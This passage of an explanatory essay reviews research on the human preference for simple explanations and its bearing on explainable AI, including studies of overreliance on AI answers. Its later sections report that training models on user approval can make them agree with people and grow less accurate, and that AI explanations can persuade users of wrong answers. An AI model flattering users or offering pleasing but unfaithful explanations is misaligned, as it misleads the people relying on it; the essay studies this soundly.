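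In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* (2019), Liquin and Lombrozo looked at how the causes combine. Each of their 544 participants compared a simple explanation with a complex one under one of three causal structures.

| Simple explanation | Complex explanation | Illustration | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause produces two separate effects | Two causes produce one effect each | One disease or two behind two symptoms | Strong, for the simple one |
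| One cause produces one effect | Two causes produce it only by acting together | A fire from lightning, or from a gas leak and a spark | Modest, for the simple one |
| One cause produces one effect | Two causes are present, either of which is enough | A plant killed by frost, or by drought and pests | For the complex one |

The last row resembles the Reddit questions, where several mechanisms each make the same outcome more likely. An extra cause can improve the fit in such cases. For example, if drought and pests each independently kill a plant half the time, a plant exposed to both dies 75% of the time.

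Liquin and Lombrozo also told some participants the base rates and likelihoods, which were equal for the two explanations. Among these participants, the preference for simplicity weakened, and the preference for complexity sometimes became a preference for simplicity. Much of the disagreement about which kind of explanation people like may therefore come from what people assume about the probabilities when they aren't told them. But the preferences didn't disappear, so accounts that have little to do with probability may still be partly right.

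### Doing more with less

Ori Friedman, Claudia Sehl and Stephanie Denison at the University of Waterloo think the preference for simplicity isn't specific to explanations. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments with 2,820 participants. Each participant learned of a simple and a complex way to bring about an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a method for producing it.

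Without statistics, people preferred both simple explanations and simple methods. When Friedman and colleagues told them how common or reliable the causes were, both preferences often shrank and even reversed. The researchers conclude that people judge explanations much as they judge plans, and like to get a result with as little as possible.

This idea is appealing and fits Lombrozo's view that explanations are for later use, but probability could produce the same parallel between methods and explanations. A two-step method has two chances to fail, just as an explanation with two causes has two chances to be false. A rare cause is both unlikely to be the explanation and inconvenient to use. To show that efficiency matters separately, an experiment would need a wasteful method that is certain to work and a wasteful explanation that is as probable as its rival.

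### Leaving out the causes that are absent

Some of the bias may come from how people interpret an explanation. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2024) describe a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always cause both problems, worn gears always cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction always causes only the skipping.

"The spring-plugs are misplaced" can mean that this fault is present, whatever the state of the gears and the winding, or that it is the only fault. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo call an explanation *agnostic* if it leaves the other causes open and *atheist* if it rules them out. The difference has a large effect on the odds when the faults are common. The faults are independent and always cause their problems, so the odds depend only on the priors.

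| How common each fault is | Other faults | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding | Odds, simple to complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of clocks | Left open | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 5:1 |
| 20% of clocks | Ruled out | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | 4:1 |
| 80% of clocks | Left open | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 5:4 |
| 80% of clocks | Ruled out | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | 1:4 |

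When 80% of clocks have each fault, only 20% lack it. The simple explanation requires two faults to be missing and the complex one requires only one, so the complex explanation is four times as probable. Someone who overlooks the missing faults will compare the 80% chance of having one fault with the 64% chance of having two, and choose the simple explanation.

In the first study, 291 adults compared explanations that stated which faults were absent. Those who judged what had caused the problems favoured the simple explanation by 1.8 points out of five when faults were rare. When faults were common, the odds were exactly reversed, so they should have favoured the complex explanation just as strongly, but they still favoured the simple one by 1.1 points. Among the 96 whose answers Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify, 43% chose the simple explanation whether faults were rare or common, and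 only 14% switched to the complex one when faults were common. A follow-up in which people rated all eight combinations of faults gave similar results.

These answers could also come from a liking for single causes, so a second study, with 389 adults, varied whether the absent causes made any difference. In one version, Machine A needs mineral and synthetic oil, Machine B needs only mineral oil and Machine C only synthetic. Both oils have been taken from the store-room. If Machine A was refilled, it makes no difference whether the others were too. In the other version, Machine A takes four ounces of oil and the others take two each, and exactly four ounces are gone. Here it does matter, because refilling all three would have used eight. The bias towards simplicity was smaller in this version. It also shrank in a third study, which described an absence as a cause with effects of its own. People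 therefore seem to neglect absent causes, though they can do better when the problem draws attention to them.

But this can't be what happened on Zorg. When Lombrozo calculated odds of 1:10 for the students who saw the most lopsided base rates, she left open whether the patient had any of the other diseases, so her figure already accounts for this neglect. If the explanations had ruled out the other diseases, the odds would have been about 1:290. A student who ignored absent diseases should still have thought two diseases ten times more probable than one, yet 39% chose the single disease.

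### Fewer causes or less effort

The bias towards simplicity also persists when people have the relevant numbers. In a second study from 2022, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 233 new participants priors and likelihoods for each explanation, based on estimates from participants in their first study. With those numbers taken into account, the simple explanation still scored 13 points higher for probability and 24 points higher for satisfaction, out of 100.

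In the first study, where people had to estimate the numbers themselves, the corresponding gap was about 28 points for both probability and satisfaction. Supplying the numbers halved the effect on probability but did not reliably change the effect on satisfaction. In the second study, raising an explanation's prior by ten points raised its probability rating by about five points but its satisfaction rating by only about two. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity partly to avoid a difficult calculation and partly for reasons unrelated to probability. One reason they suggest is that simple explanations are easier to process.

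That suggestion has since become a challenge to the whole line of research. An explanation with one cause is usually also shorter and easier to hold in mind, so experiments that vary the number of causes usually vary mental effort too. The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* separates structural simplicity, which is the number of causes, from cognitive simplicity, which is how easy an explanation is to process. In its studies, people sometimes overrated the posterior probability of simple explanations. Although the number of causes stayed the same, this bias disappeared when the complex explanation was presented in a more accessible form. It also disappeared after people had seen several similar scenarios.

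The preprint also reports no bias towards simplicity in people's estimates of priors. Their mathematical errors favoured the *complex* explanation. The 2022 results are compatible with this, even though participants gave the simple explanation an average prior of 33% and the complex one 23%, because one disease should be more probable than two. If the three diseases are independent and equally common, participants who multiplied correctly would have averaged about 18% for the pair, given how widely their estimates varied, so 23% is too high. However, the participants may have thought that the diseases tend to occur together.

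People don't seem to have a prior favoring simple explanations when asked for it directly, which is a serious problem for Lombrozo's reading of the 4:1 bias as a prior. The 2007 design may also have encouraged the bias, because each student answered a single unfamiliar problem, full of invented names, in which the complex explanation took more effort to think about.

Even the results of Experiment 4 have two possible readings. Most of the preference for simple explanations went away when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both diseases. That figure supplied the missing probability, but it also made the problem easier to think about by turning two diseases into one group of aliens with one number. The results from Lagnado's graduate students fit both readings too, because the students knew the joint probabilities and had seen the same problem several times.

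The evidence that simple explanations appeal because they are easier to process is also inconclusive. Seeing similar scenarios repeatedly makes the explanations familiar, but it also gives people practice with the probabilities, and a clearer description may help them compare the odds. Root simplicity further complicates this account. In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, most people preferred an explanation with three diseases to one with two, provided that one of the three accounted for the others. If ease of processing explains this, a connected story must be easier to process than a shorter list. That is plausible, especially as the two-disease explanation also had to say that a disease was absent, but researchers would need to measure it. Even if a bias in judgments of probability disappeared, people could still find simple explanations more satisfying.

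Another preprint, *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations*, offers evidence that simplicity is more than a shortcut. Across two studies, 766 participants chose the likelier of two explanations, with instructions that stressed either accuracy or efficiency, and reported what information they had relied on. They used simplicity more when aiming for accuracy. They generally combined it with probability information, and its use was associated with slower but more accurate judgments.

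If people turned to simplicity only to save effort, they should have used it more when efficiency was the goal. The result does little to challenge Friedman and colleagues' account, which is about efficient causes, not quick thinking. It also doesn't rule out an effect of processing ease. People can deliberately consider how many causes an explanation has and, without noticing, also favour whichever explanation is easier to process. If asked what they relied on, they would report only the deliberate part.

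An experiment to separate these accounts would vary the number of causes and the effort independently. In the Zorg task, half of the participants could first learn a short name for having both Morad's disease and a Humel infection, until the pair was as familiar as any single disease. For the other half, the pair would keep its two names and the single disease would have a long, awkward description. Everyone would learn how many aliens had each disease alone and how many had exactly the two. These numbers would be equal, and the diseases would always cause their symptoms, so participants would have no reason to guess at priors or likelihoods or to overlook absent diseases. Some participants would rate how probable the explanations were, and others how satisfying.

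If people care about the number of causes, they should favour the single disease in both groups. If they care about ease, the group with the awkward description should favour the pair. If people use simplicity only as a substitute for missing probabilities, neither group should have a preference. The satisfaction ratings might well differ from the probability ratings, as they did in 2022. A third task, in which participants choose the easiest way to give an alien both symptoms, would test whether preferences for explanations still follow preferences for methods when probability is no longer a factor.

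## Satisfying AI explanations and the risk of misleading users

Whichever of these accounts is right, people sometimes accept an explanation because it is simple, even though it is probably false. This is also a problem for engineers who build AI systems that explain their own decisions, a field known as explainable AI. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that researchers in the field were designing explanations for themselves instead of for users. They checked a workshop's reading list and found 17 papers on explainable AI. Eleven of these cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one had built its method on such research. The list also included a survey by Lombrozo on the subject they wanted the field to read about, but they left it out of the count because it was about human explanation.

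They proposed that designers use people's preferences for simple and general explanations as criteria for AI systems. They knew from Lombrozo's 2007 experiments that people prefer simple explanations even over more likely ones. They wrote that simple explanations may be better for establishing trust, "if this is the primary goal of the explanation", but didn't discuss whether trust should be the primary goal.

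Simplicity is still valuable, because people can't check an explanation they can't follow. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe a program that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It added up separate contributions from age, asthma and other factors, and doctors could see each one on a graph. One graph showed that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. The researchers concluded that asthma patients in the data had probably done better because doctors treated their lung problems quickly. The program was accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't received that care.

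The graphs were a *faithful explanation*, one that reflects how the system produced its output. This was possible because the program was fairly simple. With a large neural network, designers usually have to explain a simplified model of it, and Weld and Bansal ask how a user could know that the simplification leaves out nothing important. They also cite Lombrozo's finding about simplicity and ask whether an explanation is meant to persuade people to accept the computer's conclusion, perhaps with a simple and plausible but unlikely story, or to teach them what is most likely true. They ask whether a system should "exploit human limitations or seek to protect us from them?"

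They suggest letting users ask for more detail until satisfied. This would help users who know what to ask. But a bad explanation can also be satisfying, so users may stop asking before they get a good one.

### How ratings could reward bad explanations

Users give high ratings to explanations that satisfy them, but a satisfying explanation can be false. A developer who trains a system on those ratings may therefore get explanations that please people whether or not they are true.

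There is good evidence that people can find an explanation satisfying even when it is poor. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read circular explanations, such as "crushed candy gives off light because crushing it can result in light." Adding technical terms about colliding leptons and electromagnetic waves raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. When jargon replaced plain words, satisfaction rose by 0.4 points even though people found the explanation harder to understand.

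Adding jargon to an explanation that already covered each step from cause to effect left satisfaction about the same, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it. Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice that a circular explanation is missing something but assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. Asking people to write their own explanation roughly halved the advantage of jargon, presumably because they found that they couldn't supply the missing part themselves.

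Earlier studies had found similar effects with terms from neuroscience and mathematics. Cruz and Lombrozo don't call the effect irrational, since a reader may treat a technical term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. In several of their experiments, jargon also made people more eager to consult an expert. This response to jargon is sensible when a chemist wrote the text, but a language model can produce the same terms without any expert understanding to support them.

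The word "simplest" alone can mislead people. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a preprint, reports experiments with 1,312 people in which labeling an explanation "simplest" biased choices beyond what base rates or the rules of probability justified. The labels "most complex" and "most unifying" had no such reliable effect. People resisted the "simplest" label better when explanations were familiar and less mathematical. An AI system could attach this label to any explanation, however many causes the explanation cites.

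The evidence about training is less direct. Developers commonly fine-tune language models on people's judgments of their responses. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this is why models explain their answers by default, since people tend to prefer longer, more detailed responses. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models could pick up jargon in the same way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite work in which training models to please users made them more likely to agree with people and less accurate. It is therefore plausible that training pushes models towards pleasing explanations, but none of these three teams tested this. To test it directly, researchers could train a model on satisfaction ratings and check whether its explanations became more satisfying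 and less true. The result would depend partly on the raters, because people who can recognise a false explanation will rate it lower.

### Explanations, sources and Theta

Kim, Lombrozo and colleagues tested how explanations affect *overreliance*, the tendency to accept an AI system's answer when it is wrong. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

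In August 2024, the researchers recruited 308 American adults for the main experiment. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose explanations the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT. Theta was right four times and wrong four times. In each set of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added links to sources and one added both. The researchers didn't tell participants whether Theta was right.

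| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Justification rating when right (1–7) | Justification rating when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. When answers appeared on their own, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

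When Theta gave an explanation without sources, participants rated its justifications almost the same whether its answers were right (5.52) or wrong (5.51). A developer who had only these ratings could not have told the true explanations from the false ones.

It doesn't follow that designers should remove explanations. If Theta is right a proportion *p* of the time, the expected share of correct decisions is:

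Sources only: 0.734*p* + 0.318(1 − *p*)

Explanation and sources: 0.799*p* + 0.231(1 − *p*)

These are equal when *p* is about 0.57. At the experiment's 50%, sources alone do slightly better, with 52.6% correct decisions against 51.5%. If Theta were right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise correct decisions from about 69% to 74%, although users would also catch fewer of its mistakes. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test. It also counts every mistake equally, although in medicine accepting one wrong answer may matter more than rejecting several correct ones.

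Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, but they still went along with the wrong answer in most cases, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so fake or irrelevant links could do harm.

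Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. The researchers did not add these contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference. People still gave the contradictory explanations an average justification rating of 5.1 out of 7.

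Kim and colleagues did not assume that Theta's explanations were faithful. They had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Yet nine of the 16 people in the first study thought that ChatGPT's responses showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step working and links to sources encouraged this belief. Users can therefore be wrong about how a system works as well as about the answer.

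Kim and colleagues did not vary how simple the explanations were, so their study doesn't show that the preference for simplicity Lombrozo describes extends to AI explanations. They list simplicity among the features for future research.

### Explanations that please and explanations that help

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose when fictional retirees should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice problems, one group read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group was told only that the best age was the one that paid the most. A third group saw the correct ages with no explanation. Everyone then did ten more problems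 without help.

The group with useful explanations was off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for the group with empty ones and 2.9 for the group with none. Yet the first two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The satisfaction measure was rather loose, since two of its three questions asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. The useful explanations scored slightly but not reliably higher on a separate measure of how much they had helped. The same researchers had found a similar gap between satisfaction and performance with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025).

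Palod and colleagues tested explanations that people see when using current language models. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates before answering.

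| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. People who saw traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. *False trust*, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation.

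Arguments for and against produced the lowest false trust, at 40.9%, and the fewest accepted wrong answers. But each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

The helpfulness ratings show more clearly how a pleasing explanation can mislead. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated one-sided arguments highest, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written these after the answers were produced. They rated the traces lowest, although these came from the model that had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. This comparison was not controlled, and people may have found some traces unhelpful because the reasoning looked wrong.

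A faithful explanation can still mislead users. In Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues' *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models described in prose which inputs had influenced each forecast. Explanations of this kind had scored highly for quality in an earlier study. When the researchers corrupted the inputs so that the forecasts became unreliable, readers spotted 30% of the bad forecasts without the prose and 15% with it. The prose accurately described the program's calculation, but the program was using false data.

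The readers in that study were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so it is no substitute for a study of people. On the other four tasks, explanations did not reliably change accuracy, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. In one of these tasks, an explanation written for a different week raised the readers' confidence about as much as the one written for the correct week.

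Explanations can also help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The study is small. Its result fits the calculation from Theta's answers, because explanations that make people follow a model will improve their decisions if the model is usually right.

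### What designers can change

One option is to state how probable the rival explanations are. A medical assistant could report that two common illnesses together are twice as likely as the single rare one that would explain all the symptoms. This idea extrapolates from Experiment 4 of Lombrozo's 2007 study, which did not involve AI. In that experiment, most of the preference for the simple explanation disappeared once students read how many aliens had both diseases. The students could rely on those figures, but an AI system would have to estimate them, and Palod and colleagues cite research showing that language models are often overconfident, especially on specialised subjects. They also cite a study in which showing a system's confidence helped people decide when to trust it but did not improve their decisions. A related approach is to give arguments for and against an answer, which needs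 no numbers, and a larger trial could establish whether it works.

The case for showing sources is stronger, because Kim and colleagues varied them at random and measured what people did. Adding sources to an explanation improved decisions whether Theta was right or wrong. Since so few people opened the links, Kim and colleagues suggest placing them above the explanation or highlighting them. They also suggest software that detects contradictions and points them out to the user, but they have not tested either idea.

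Developers can also measure users' decisions instead of their satisfaction. In the Social Security study, satisfaction with the agent did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, but users' performance on ten problems without help did. A good test should include many cases where the system is wrong and report them separately from the cases where it is right. If a system is right 95% of the time, users who accept everything will score 95%, and the average won't show that they never catch a mistake. The test should also include unusual inputs like the corrupted electricity data, because in that study the explanations did harm only where the forecasts were wrong.
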